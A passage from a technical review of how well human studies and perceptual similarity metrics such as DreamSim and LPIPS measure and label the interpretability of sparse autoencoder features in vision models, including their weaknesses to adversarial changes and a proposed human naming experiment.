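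The 2023 data from Zimmermann and colleagues include a confidence rating and a reaction time for every choice. A researcher could use them to check whether people were slower or less sure on trials where most of DreamSim's margin comes from elimination.

### Clicking on a feature and describing it

Besides dropping the forced choice, Colin and colleagues stopped testing single neurons, because of their earlier work. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) reports three forced-choice experiments with 481 people on ResNet-50 and VGG16. The experiments compared neurons with directions found by non-negative matrix factorisation, which, like a sparse autoencoder, rebuilds activations from a learned dictionary. People recognised the common pattern more reliably for the directions, especially in deeper layers. ResNet-50 was easier to interpret than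 VGG16 only when the comparison used directions, because ResNet-50's neurons mix more meanings. The advantage of directions over neurons fits one of the exploratory MIS tests, in which autoencoder features scored higher than the units of a ResNet-50 layer.

The 2026 study therefore used sparse autoencoder features from the final representations of six vision transformers. ViT-S and ViT-B were trained on category labels. The other four are foundation models, which are large models trained for general use. CLIP and SigLIP were trained on images with captions, and DINOv2 and DINOv3 on images alone. Colin and colleagues drew one photograph from each of 559 broad ImageNet categories and chose the three features that most influenced each model's classification of it. This gave 1,677 trials per model and about 5,900 distinct features across all six models.

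For each feature, participants saw a synthesised image, nine strongly activating photographs, and, for each photograph, a heatmap of where the feature is active. The heatmaps came from RISE, a method that hides random parts of an image and records how the activation changes. Participants saw no weakly activating images, so they had nothing to eliminate.

In the clicking test, which the paper calls localizability, participants clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to be. Let p be the share of the photograph's heatmap values that are no higher than the value at the click, and let p_μ be the same share for the heatmap's average value. The score is

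s = 0.5 · p / p_μ if p is below p_μ, and s = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − p_μ)/(1 − p_μ) otherwise.

If the heatmap's average value is higher than 70% of its values, a click on a spot with a value higher than 91% of them scores 0.85, and a click on a spot with a value higher than 35% of them scores 0.25.

A score of 0.5 corresponds to a spot of average activation, while random clicking would score 0.40 in this example. People don't click at random, though. Someone who always clicks on the main object will score well whenever the feature lies there, whether or not they understand the feature. Repeating the test with mid-ranked examples, as in the forced-choice control, would show how much this habit helps.

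In the describing test, participants wrote one sentence about what the feature represents and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Colin and colleagues first called this test nameability and later semanticity. They scored the descriptions for plausibility and agreement. Plausibility is the average CLIP similarity between a description and nine small crops, one from the most active region of each example photograph. Agreement is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature, measured with a sentence-embedding language model.

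About 440 people took part, and the 377 who passed the quality checks gave about 13,400 responses. The describing test covered roughly 300 features per model, with about three descriptions per feature.

### What people could find and name

The table shows median scores for clicking, plausibility and agreement, and average confidence. Clicking scores are percentages, and a spot of average activation scores 50. Plausibility scores are about 0.19 when descriptions are paired with the wrong features' images.

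| Model | Clicking | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (labels) | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B (labels) | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

ViT-B scored higher than all four foundation models, which are about the same size, on clicking, plausibility and agreement. The models also ranked similarly on the three measures, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.84. This is reassuring because pointing and writing are very different tasks, but the correlations compare model averages. Individual features can still be easy to find and hard to name, or the reverse, and Colin and colleagues show examples of both.

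The choice of features may partly explain the ranking. The features tested were those that matter most for classifying ImageNet photographs, and a model trained on category labels may well have features that correspond to nameable objects. The features of a foundation model that are most useful for other tasks might rank higher.

The size of the gap also depends on the method used to make the heatmaps. When Colin and colleagues rescored the same clicks using HSIC heatmaps instead, ViT-B stayed first, but its lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and ViT-S fell from second to fourth. The poor results for DINOv2 and SigLIP are better supported than the general claim about foundation models.

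Some features may not suit a clicking test. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) reports that some autoencoder features are most active in patches scattered across the image, far from anything that explains the activation. Transformers pass information between patches, so a feature can be active in one patch because of something in another. RISE should reduce this problem, because it measures which parts of the image affect the activation. But a feature for "crowded scene" might still have no particular place to click, even if it is easy to name.

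People's confidence correlated only weakly with their success (0.34 with plausibility and 0.30 with agreement). DINOv2 drew the highest confidence of the six models, so a study that asked only whether a set of images seems to make sense would have ranked it first. But it came last on clicking and agreement, so people often felt they understood features they could not locate or describe consistently.

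Colin and colleagues conclude that interpretability is unrelated to a model's ability, because neither clicking nor describing correlated significantly with performance on three visual tasks. For ImageNet accuracy, the correlation was −0.48 with clicking and −0.60 with plausibility. The DreamSim-based MIS had a correlation of about −0.5 with accuracy across 835 models. Colin and colleagues tested only six models, so the −0.48 from their human data is consistent with both no correlation and the MIS result.

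### CLIP as the scorer of names

The plausibility score uses CLIP to measure whether a person's description fits the images, so it replaces one proxy with another. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that an outside model has its own biases and can't establish what a feature truly represents. They used the same scorer for all six models to keep those biases constant, but this doesn't remove every problem because one of the six models is CLIP itself.

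When six other models that connect images with text repeated the scoring, their scores for individual descriptions correlated with the originals at between about 0.7 and 0.9. Among the models of ViT-B's size, ViT-B always came first and SigLIP last. The middle of the ranking was less stable. For example, CLIP ranked third by its own scoring but fifth by BLIP's.

CLIP also scores good descriptions only slightly higher than mediocre ones. For a feature that responds to a stingray's eyes, "stingray" and "stingray's bulging eyes" both scored 0.312 when CLIP compared them with whole photographs. With crops, "stingray's bulging eyes" scored 0.290 and "stingray" scored 0.261. Because the score uses only strongly activating images, it gives little or no penalty to a description that is too general, a bias that Oikarinen and colleagues found in many tests of labels.

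The agreement score doesn't depend on CLIP but gives a similar ranking, so the finding that people describe ViT-B's features best probably isn't caused by scoring with CLIP. But people can agree on a wrong name, such as "spider" for a feature that responds to webs.

Other naming studies also rely on CLIP. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a pilot in which four people and two AI models wrote descriptions for 100 autoencoder features after looking at generated images. The researchers used CLIP text embeddings to measure how much the descriptions varied. To test whether a similarity model can stand in for people, it would be better to have people decide whether two descriptions mean the same thing.

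### Coarse-grained and fine-grained similarity

Colin and colleagues also looked for properties of a model that are associated with interpretable features. They compared the models' representations with human similarity judgements from two datasets, THINGS and NIGHTS. The THINGS judgements are mostly coarse-grained (for example, whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass), while the NIGHTS judgements concern finer differences within a category.

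Agreement with THINGS had a correlation of 0.84 with clicking scores (p = 0.036, so a correlation at least this strong would appear by chance about 4% of the time if no link existed). Its correlations with the two scores for descriptions, plausibility and agreement, were about 0.85. Agreement with NIGHTS was not significantly correlated with clicking scores (−0.41, p = 0.42) or with either description score.

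This result concerns the models whose features people were trying to understand, not the metrics used to judge those features. It therefore may not count against DreamSim, whose tuning on NIGHTS raised its agreement with fine-grained judgements and lowered it on THINGS. A model whose own features are hard to understand can still be useful for judging other models' features. DINOv2's features did badly in this study, but it worked well as the encoder behind the MonoSemanticity score, which usually agreed with people about which of two features was more coherent.

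The other serious limit is the sample of only six models. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.1 to 0.98 for the THINGS correlation and about −0.9 to 0.6 for the NIGHTS correlation. These intervals overlap, so the data don't establish that coarse-grained agreement matters more.

Even the significance of the THINGS result depends on the choice of statistic. The main paper describes its correlations as Spearman's, which use only the order of the models. But with six models and no ties, a Spearman correlation can't equal the reported 0.84, because the nearest possible values are 0.83 and 0.89. *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, an August 2026 conference abstract by Colin, Oliver and Serre, lists each model's scores. These scores give a Pearson correlation of 0.84, but their Spearman correlation is 0.77, which isn't significant.

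According to the abstract, the models' scores range only from 83.5% to 87.8% on NIGHTS, and from 40.8% to 50.7% on THINGS, where guessing would score 33%. A correlation is harder to detect when one of the quantities barely varies, so the lack of a correlation with NIGHTS may be due more to the choice of models than to the nature of fine-grained similarity.

A third dataset, Levels, gives weaker evidence in the same direction as THINGS. It groups human judgements by how far apart the categories are. The correlation with clicking was 0.71 for coarse-grained judgements, 0.58 for intermediate ones and 0.20 for fine-grained ones. The correlations are in the expected order, but none is significant.

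The best predictor was locality, which measures how much a feature's activity concentrates in a small part of the image and doesn't involve similarity judgements. It correlated at 0.91 with clicking, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement. Colin and colleagues point out that locality and coarse-grained agreement may vary together across models, and six models are too few to separate their effects.

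### DINOv2 tuned to human judgements

Changing one model and measuring the effect gives better evidence of cause than comparing six models that differ in many ways. Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) did this with DINOv2 in a workshop paper, *Does Human-Alignment Benefit Interpretability?* They ran the clicking test on the original model, a version tuned on NIGHTS, and DINOv3, and analysed responses from 119 people.

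| Model | NIGHTS | ImageNet accuracy | Clicking |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 86.8% | 84.0% | 71.2 |
| DINOv3 | 87.8% | 83.9% | 78.1 |
| DINOv2 tuned on NIGHTS | 95.5% | 77.0% | 86.8 |

The tuned model's features were significantly easier to locate than those of DINOv2 or DINOv3, which did not differ significantly from each other. Training on fine-grained judgements raised the clicking score by more than 15 points, even though agreement with such judgements didn't predict clicking scores across the six models.

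The two findings conflict less than they seem to. The tuned model lies far outside the narrow range of NIGHTS scores in the larger study. Adding it to the six would change the correlation between NIGHTS and clicking from −0.41 to about +0.37, which shows how much one model can matter in so small a sample. (The comparison is rough, because the larger study also excluded features that are active over more than a tenth of the patches.)

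Locality may explain the improvement. Colin and colleagues found that tuning confined the features to smaller regions and made them depend less on the surrounding scene. They also found that the synthesised images for these features were less visually rich. These changes could make a feature easier to point to without making it more meaningful. A detector for a patch of brown fur is easier to locate than one for "a dog being walked", but it is less informative about what the model has recognised. The seven-point fall in ImageNet accuracy is consistent with this explanation, as are the losses that Sundaram and colleagues measured after tuning models on NIGHTS.

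The workshop paper used only the clicking test, so it doesn't show whether people could name the tuned model's features more easily. Nor does it show what tuning on coarse-grained judgements would do, although Colin and colleagues suggest odd-one-out judgements like those in THINGS as a promising training signal. A publication list on the profile page ELLIS Alicante's *Julien Colin* includes a paper for a December 2026 workshop titled *Does Human-Semantic Alignment Make Model Features Easier to Learn?*

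In another workshop paper, *From Interpretability Methods to Interpretable Models*, Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) argue more generally that researchers have to measure whether people can understand a model and can't infer it from something else. That rule is too strict for metrics, since a well-tested metric is a reasonable basis for inference. But the tests of DreamSim so far have used forced choices, and a researcher who wants to name features needs a test that involves naming them.

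### An experiment with human names

The existing data aren't enough for that test. They contain only about three descriptions per feature, which is too few to tell how nameable any one feature is. Colin and colleagues deliberately spread their responses over many features, because a pilot with 80 DINOv2 units had shown that adding units stabilizes a model's average faster than adding trials per unit. Testing a metric requires fewer features and more people describing each one.

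There is a precedent in the work on THINGS. As Colin and colleagues recount, 20 people looked at images sorted along each of the dimensions that underlie the odd-one-out judgements and gave each dimension a label, and the most common label became its name. In a further check, 20 people placed new images along each dimension after seeing examples. A similar experiment for learned features could run as follows:

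1. Choose 200 features that cover the whole range of DreamSim-based scores, including ones that the metric rates as incoherent.
2. Show each feature to 20 people, with images from all levels of activation, and ask for a short name. Let them answer that no single name fits.
3. Have other people decide which names mean the same thing, and record the share of participants who gave the most common one.
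4. Give that name, without the example images, to a new group and ask them to predict which new photographs activate the feature. This catches names that people agree on but that are wrong.
5. Build a reference set with labelled photographs for all the names, let DreamSim assign each feature the label of its nearest images, and count how often the label matches the human one.

The third step would benefit from a "maybe" option when people judge whether two names are equivalent. Oikarinen (2026) makes a similar suggestion in *Beyond Top Activations* for human ratings of neuron labels, where a yes-or-no answer can hide ambiguity.

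The experiment would separately test whether a metric can filter features and whether it can label them. Steps 1 to 4 would test whether a high MIS or coherence score predicts that people can name a feature correctly, which is what a researcher needs from a filter. Step 5 would test whether the metric can be used to choose the name. A metric could work for one use but not the other. For example, a feature that responds to green things could get a high score but the label "frog".

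The naming stage would be cheap. Colin and colleagues paid $2.95 for a session of 10 to 13 minutes. If each person described 30 features in a session of that length, 4,000 descriptions would cost about $400 before the platform's fees. With 200 features, if the true correlation between DreamSim's scores and human agreement were 0.5, the measured correlation would fall between about 0.4 and 0.6, which is precise enough to tell a useful filter from a useless one.

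Step 5 should compare DreamSim with LPIPS, with a language-based method such as CLIP-Dissect, and with DreamSim's own three networks before tuning. The last comparison matters most for judging whether human similarity judgements help to label features. If the untuned networks' labels match the human name as often as DreamSim's do, tuning on the human judgements in NIGHTS has not improved the labels.

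## Which features and images the metrics misjudge

A feature has many top-activating images, so a metric can mislabel some of them and still give the feature the right label. Suppose nine images each have a 71% chance of getting the right label, and the mistakes are independent. More than half of the nine will then get the right label about 91% of the time. But if the metric mislabels particular kinds of image, all nine may be of one such kind, and a vote among them doesn't help.

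### People and LPIPS on the same matching task

The 71% is LPIPS's score in the human test that most resembles nearest-reference assignment. In *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2021) studied whether images that a network represents alike also look alike to people. They started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until the network's activations in its second-to-last layer nearly matched those for a chosen photograph. Workers on Mechanical Turk then matched each reconstruction to one of three photographs, so guessing would give 33%. LPIPS was scored on the same task, with the photograph at the smallest distance from the reconstruction taken as its answer.

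In another task, people and LPIPS classified each reconstruction as closer to the photograph or to the noise it started from. The table shows how often they chose the right photograph in each task. The robust networks were trained on images altered to fool them, which is called adversarial training.

| Network, trained on ImageNet | People, three photographs | LPIPS, three photographs | People, photograph or noise | LPIPS, photograph or noise |
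|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 99.5% | 71.2% | 99.5% | 53.6% |
| Robust ResNet-18 | 96.0% | 65.3% | 93.2% | 53.4% |
| Robust VGG16 | 91.8% | 70.3% | 95.5% | 59.4% |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 38.4% | 35.4% | 5.3% | 0.4% |
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 33.3% | 34.6% | 0.0% | 1.1% |
| Ordinary VGG16 | 34.0% | 34.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Nanda and colleagues conclude that LPIPS is a reliable proxy because it ranks the networks much as people do. LPIPS separates the robust networks from the ordinary ones, whose reconstructions hardly resemble the photographs, and it puts four robust networks trained on the smaller CIFAR-10 images in the same order as people do. Among the three robust ImageNet networks, however, people did better with ResNet-18 than with VGG16, while LPIPS did better with VGG16.

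A metric can rank networks well while mislabelling many single images, because the ranking only requires a higher score for the better network. LPIPS scored 71% on reconstructions from the robust version of ResNet-50 and 35% on those from the other version. That gap is large enough to rank the two correctly, but LPIPS still matched 29% of the robust version's reconstructions to the wrong photograph. Some of its correct answers were also lucky guesses. If LPIPS recognised the right photograph in some trials and guessed among the three options in the rest, a score of 71.2% means that it recognised about 57%, compared with 99% for people. People still scored 97.1% on a harder version of the task, in which the three photographs were similar. A real reference set would offer many more wrong answers than the two in each trial.

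The errors look systematic. LPIPS scored below people for all seven robust networks, by 6 to 10 points on CIFAR-10 and 21 to 31 on ImageNet. It also rated nearly half of the robust ResNet-50's reconstructions as closer to random noise than to the photograph, a mistake people almost never made. The reconstructions probably keep traces of the noise that affect LPIPS but that people overlook.

These figures are averages over four versions of LPIPS, based on AlexNet or VGG, with and without weights fitted to human judgements. For the robust ImageNet networks, the versions typically differed from the average by about 20 points on the choice between photograph and noise, so some versions must do much better than others. Nanda and colleagues didn't test DreamSim. The DreamSim-based MIS tracked human scores on synthesised visualisations, but only in averages over whole models. Labelling a feature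 from photographs is therefore safer than labelling it from synthesised images, especially with LPIPS.

### Textures

DreamSim handles textures better than LPIPS does. *Learning a Maximum Entropy Model for Visual Textures using Diffusion* compared the metrics on real crops and imitations of nine textures, such as grass and marble. For seven of the textures, DreamSim gave two real crops a smaller average distance than it gave a real crop and any of the imitations. DISTS did so for four textures and LPIPS for none.

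For grass, the DreamSim distance was 0.198 between two real crops and 0.294 between a real crop and an imitation made with VGG's activations. The corresponding LPIPS distances were 0.288 and 0.272, so under LPIPS the imitation was slightly closer to the real crop than another real crop was.

The test may be somewhat unfair to LPIPS. Each imitation reproduces the average statistics of 10,000 crops, and an image near the average of a group tends to be closer to the group's members than they are to one another. The researchers also assumed, without asking anyone, that people would find the real crops most alike.

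De Paolis, Baroni and colleagues (2026), in *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models*, showed 51 people three greyscale textures for a fifth of a second and asked which was the odd one out. Two textures came from one source, such as photographs or one of three texture-generating programs, and the third from another. The representations of three vision transformers (CLIP, DINOv2 and an image generator called iGPT) predicted people's performance better than those of VGG-19.

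This favours DreamSim, which is built from transformers, over LPIPS and DISTS, which use older convolutional networks. But de Paolis and colleagues tested networks rather than finished metrics, and VGG-19 was the only convolutional network they tested, so its poor result may not apply to others.

LPIPS matches human choices best in a network's early layers, where many features respond to colours and textures. This is consistent with the texture results because the forced-choice test is easier, as its two queries usually look very different. A metric can tell grass from a brick wall and still fail to tell grass from a good imitation of grass. Labelling a texture feature falls between these tasks in difficulty, since the candidate labels might include "grass", "fur" and "carpet".

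### Images with two readings

Some images have no single right label. In *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 300 pictures that range from duck-like to rabbit-like, mixing the text embeddings of "a duck" and "a rabbit" in five proportions, from 30% to 70% rabbit. People chose which animal they saw, and eight classifiers trained on ImageNet classified the same pictures.

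For pictures ranging from a duck to a rabbit, people switched from "duck" to "rabbit" near the middle. The classifiers switched earlier, so they called more of the mixed pictures rabbits. Most of them also switched over a narrower range than people did. The difference was similar but smaller for pictures between an elephant and a rabbit, except that AlexNet, one of the networks used in LPIPS, favoured the elephant.

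The experiment tested classifiers, so it doesn't show where LPIPS or DreamSim would place the boundary between the two readings, but it suggests that a metric built on such networks could consistently favour one. A feature whose images all look half duck and half rabbit would then get the label "rabbit" from nearly every image, and that agreement would look like strong evidence. DreamSim's training data would do little to prevent this, because NIGHTS was filtered to remove the triplets on which people disagreed.

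### Changes that people can't see

Perceptual metrics use neural networks and so share their vulnerability to adversarial changes, which are small edits to an image designed to produce a wrong answer. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (Ghildyal and Liu, 2023) measured this weakness on 12,227 cases from BAPPS in which all five human judges chose the same altered copy as closer to the original.

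The main attack takes the copy that the metric rates as closer and calculates how each pixel affects that rating. It then changes the pixels slightly in the direction that worsens the rating most, and repeats this up to 30 times or until the metric rates the other copy as closer. No pixel changes by more than 1.5% of the range from black to white. Another attack changes a single pixel, but by any amount.

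The table shows how often each attack reversed a metric's judgement that had agreed with people's. The last column shows the results when Ghildyal and Liu tested the other metrics on a smaller set of images altered to fool the AlexNet version of LPIPS.

| Metric | Tiny changes to many pixels | One changed pixel | Changes made to fool LPIPS (AlexNet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel differences | 24% | 43% | 12% |
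| SSIM | 54% | 18% | 26% |
| DISTS | 21% | 67% | 33% |
| LPIPS (VGG) | 88% | 66% | 43% |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 78% | 82% | – |

DreamSim is also vulnerable to altered images. In *LipSim*, Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023) altered the reference images in NIGHTS but not the two options. They measured the size of a change as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. DreamSim agreed with people 96.2% of the time on the original images, 46.3% after changes of size 0.5 and 0.9% after changes of size 2.

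In one test, researchers altered 500 ImageNet photographs to make their DreamSim distance from the originals as large as possible. The average distance reached about 0.6, which is normal for pictures of different things, although the altered copies looked the same as the originals. Similar changes gave some photographs a different nearest neighbour in a collection of 500 images. A method that labels features by nearest neighbour would then take the label from the wrong reference image.

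These results exaggerate the danger for ordinary photographs, which nobody has altered to fool a metric. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, found that LPIPS does well on changes designed mostly to fool classifiers instead. They collected about 14,000 answers from people who saw a photograph and an altered copy for one second each and said whether the two differed. Across seven kinds of attack at three strengths, the average LPIPS distance correlated at 0.94 with the share of people who noticed a difference. This is again a correlation between averages, so the agreement on single images may be lower.

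An attack matters when someone has a reason to change the result, such as a developer who wants a worrying feature to look harmless or a researcher searching for images that score well. The procedure that synthesises a visualisation also adjusts pixels to raise a number, so it can introduce patterns that affect a network but that people barely notice.

### Prototypes that match the wrong thing

The distance between a network's activations can be a misleading measure of similarity, even in a network designed to explain its classifications by showing similar images. ProtoPNet classifies a photograph by comparing parts of it with prototypes, which are small patches from the training images. For example, it might identify a bird's species by matching the bird's head to a prototype showing the head of another bird of that species. The network measures each match by the distance between activations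 and shows the matching patches as its explanation.

In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) trained three versions of ProtoPNet on photographs of 200 bird species. They tested whether image patches with similar representations in the network also look alike to people, and whether the reverse holds. They found failures in both directions.

One experiment tested whether patches that a network represents as similar also look alike, by adding noise too faint for people to notice to parts of a photograph. The network then matched a prototype of a bird's head to the bird's stomach, with a higher similarity score than it had given the real head. It still named the species correctly, so checking its accuracy wouldn't have exposed the false explanation.

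The other experiment used heavy JPEG compression, an ordinary way to shrink image files, rather than a deliberate attack. Hoffmann and colleagues compressed the training photographs of half the species. When they tested the network on uncompressed photographs of those species, the similarity to the prototypes fell sharply, although the compressed and uncompressed versions looked nearly the same. The network had learned to use the traces of compression, but the matching patches did not show this.

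LPIPS and DreamSim work differently, since they use general-purpose networks and human judgements. Fitting LPIPS to human choices about compressed images may also have made it less sensitive to JPEG damage. Still, the JPEG experiment shows that an unnoticed property of the files can affect a match. If all the zebra images in a reference set come from one heavily compressed source, other compressed images could match "zebra" too closely. A researcher can test for this by compressing the feature's images and checking whether the label changes.

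### Medical images

Hoffmann and colleagues warn that such errors are harder to catch in medicine. Few people can tell whether two patches of a scan show the same disease, while anyone can see that a stomach isn't a head.

Studies of medical images report problems with these metrics, but the problems concern image quality rather than feature labels. *A Study of Why We Need to Reassess Full Reference Image Quality* collects cases from CT, MRI, X-ray, photoacoustic imaging and pathology in which experts found that pixel differences, SSIM or LPIPS misjudged images. *M3-Score* (2026), a paper on computer-generated X-rays and other radiology images, notes that LPIPS is biased because it uses a network trained on ImageNet's everyday photographs. It also describes cases in which pixel differences and SSIM missed local errors in a scan's structure.

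LPIPS averages distances over the whole image, so a small but important detail has little effect on the result. Suppose a tumour covers 1% of a scan and differs by 0.50 from the healthy tissue in another patient's scan, while the rest of the two scans differ by 0.05. The average distance is 0.0545, compared with 0.05 if there were no tumour. Ordinary differences between patients could easily hide a gap of 0.0045, so the nearest reference image might well have the wrong diagnosis. Cropping to the active region would give the tumour more weight, but the metric would still rely on a network that has learned little about tumours.

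### When the metric and the model share errors

A metric is most useful when its mistakes are unrelated to those of the model it is used to evaluate. Suppose a model trained on ImageNet represents cows and empty green fields similarly because cows often appear in green fields. A feature that responds to both should get a low coherence score. But if the metric's network learned the same association from the same photographs, the metric may rate the images as similar and give the feature a high score.

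Attacks on LPIPS give some evidence that related metrics share errors. Image changes designed to reverse the AlexNet version's judgements also reversed 43% of the VGG version's, but only 26% of SSIM's and 12% of those based on pixel differences. The two versions use different networks, but both networks were trained on ImageNet, and both versions use the same human data and formula.

Metrics that use the same network can still make different errors. The same changes reversed only 13% of the judgements made by ST-LPIPS, a modified LPIPS that also uses AlexNet but tolerates small shifts in position. In the texture test, LPIPS rated the imitations made with VGG's activations as closer than real crops for seven of the nine textures. DISTS, which also uses VGG, made that mistake for only one. The way a metric compares activations can therefore matter as much as which network produces them.

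DreamSim combines three networks whose similarity judgments are not independent. De Paolis and colleagues found that CLIP, DINOv2 and iGPT gave largely matching judgments of which textures are similar, even for simple patterns of black and white squares. VGG-19's judgments differed from theirs on artificial textures, but were closer on photographs of textures and largely matched on photographs of objects. A second metric of a different design may therefore be most informative for texture features. For objects, the agreement among all the networks could mean either that they are right or that they share a bias.

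A related problem affects FID, a common score for image generators that compares images through a network trained to recognise objects. According to *Learning a Maximum Entropy Model for Visual Textures using Diffusion*, FID is closely tied to ImageNet's categories and has proved a poor measure of quality for images of other things. LPIPS works differently but also depends on networks trained on ImageNet. None of these studies measures how much shared training affects the labels of learned features.

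### Raising the score without making features clearer

A score can also go wrong when someone tries to improve it. Nanda and colleagues show how much the score can change while the model stays the same. To reconstruct a photograph xₜ from its activations g(xₜ), they looked for the image x that minimises

‖g(xₜ) − g(x)‖ / ‖g(xₜ)‖ + λR(x)

The first part makes the network represent x like the photograph. R adds a preference for some kinds of image, and λ sets its strength. They compared three choices of R: none, a preference for natural-looking images, and a preference for images at a large LPIPS distance from the photograph, with R set to minus that distance. The table shows how often the resulting reconstruction was closer in LPIPS distance to the photograph than to the starting noise.

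| Network | No preference | Natural-looking images | Large LPIPS distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.3% | 41.4% | 1.0% |
| Ordinary ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.0% | 16.3% | 0.0% |
| Robust ResNet-50, ImageNet | 51.0% | 45.8% | 14.0% |

The same robust VGG16 seems to share almost nothing with human vision in one column and a good deal in another. The preference for natural-looking images uses the same kinds of constraint that researchers add when they synthesise feature visualisations, so these constraints may account for some of a visualisation's clarity. Nanda and colleagues recommend comparing models without any image preference.

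Training a model to score well causes a worse version of the same problem, because it changes millions of weights to raise the score. Zimmermann and colleagues saw this danger in training networks to have a high MIS.

A higher score can also reflect a real improvement. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, adversarial training raised LPIPS's accuracy in the matching task from 35.4% to 71.2%, and people's accuracy from 38.4% to 99.5%. The training did not use LPIPS, so it did not push the network to exploit the metric's weaknesses.

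Laidlaw and colleagues used LPIPS in training to limit how far the training images could change, rather than as a score to raise. On 100 ImageNet categories, their classifier correctly classified 32.5% of photographs under all five attacks, none of which it had trained on. The best classifier trained on one of those attacks managed 12.3%. This gain is convincing because the final test didn't depend on LPIPS. Computing the LPIPS distance from the classifier's own activations worked better on the ImageNet categories, while using a separate AlexNet worked better on CIFAR-10.

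### Ways to check a label

The distances can help identify doubtful labels. In Ghildyal and Liu's data, the two LPIPS distances differed by an average of 0.169 when LPIPS agreed with the unanimous judges and only 0.024 when it didn't. A small gap between the best two labels should likewise suggest that the label is doubtful, although a systematic error can produce a wrong label with a large gap.

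Comparing several metrics helps if their errors are unrelated. Suppose two metrics each mislabel 20% of features. If their errors are independent, both are right for 64% of features and both are wrong for 4%, so at most about 6% of the labels they agree on are wrong. If they make exactly the same errors, 20% of those labels are wrong. DreamSim and a text-based method are therefore a better pair than two versions of LPIPS, although a text-based method that uses CLIP shares one of DreamSim's networks.

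Researchers can also search for images on which two measures disagree. *Learning a Maximum Entropy Model for Visual Textures using Diffusion* does this with two texture models, searching for an image that matches the original under one model but differs greatly from it under the other. When VGG's statistics were held fixed, the search produced harsh, fine-grained noise that is easily visible. A similar search with LPIPS and DreamSim would produce useful test images for people to judge.

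A more robust metric reduces the risk from adversarial changes but may lose some accuracy. Ghazanfari and colleagues designed LipSim so that a change of a given size can't move the distance by more than that size. This gives a guarantee for each choice between two images. No change smaller than

R = M / ‖f(x₀) − f(x₁)‖

can reverse it, where M is the gap between the two distances and f(x₀) and f(x₁) are the embeddings of the two options. If the gap is 0.10 and the embeddings are 0.5 apart, R is 0.2. LipSim still agreed with people 72.2% of the time after changes of size 2, when DreamSim was almost always wrong. On unaltered images it scored 85.6%, more than ten points below DreamSim. Croce and colleagues lost much less accuracy with their robust versions of CLIP, but some of those labelled photographs less accurately after tuning on NIGHTS.

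Even with these checks, people still need to judge a sample of the labels. If they examine 100 randomly chosen labels and find 90 correct, the true share of correct labels is probably between 84% and 96%. But a random sample can miss errors concentrated in one type of feature. If 5% of features respond to textures, the sample will contain only about five of them, too few to reveal that most texture labels are wrong. Sampling textures, objects and close calls separately is better.

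The table lists rules of thumb based on this evidence. Most of the evidence comes from tests on single images, so researchers still need to test the rules on learned features.

| Situation | What to do with the metric's label |
|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs of objects, with a clear gap between the best two labels, agreement from an unrelated method, and few errors in a human sample of similar features | Trust it |
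| The best two labels are almost equally close, or the images have two readings | Check it |
| The feature responds to a texture | Check it, and prefer DreamSim to LPIPS |
| The feature's images and the reference images come from differently processed sources | Check it |
| The images are synthesised or reconstructed | Check it if it comes from DreamSim, and don't use it if it comes from LPIPS |
| The images are medical or otherwise specialised, and experts haven't tested the metric on them | Don't use it |
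| Someone has altered the images or trained the model to suit the metric | Don't use it |
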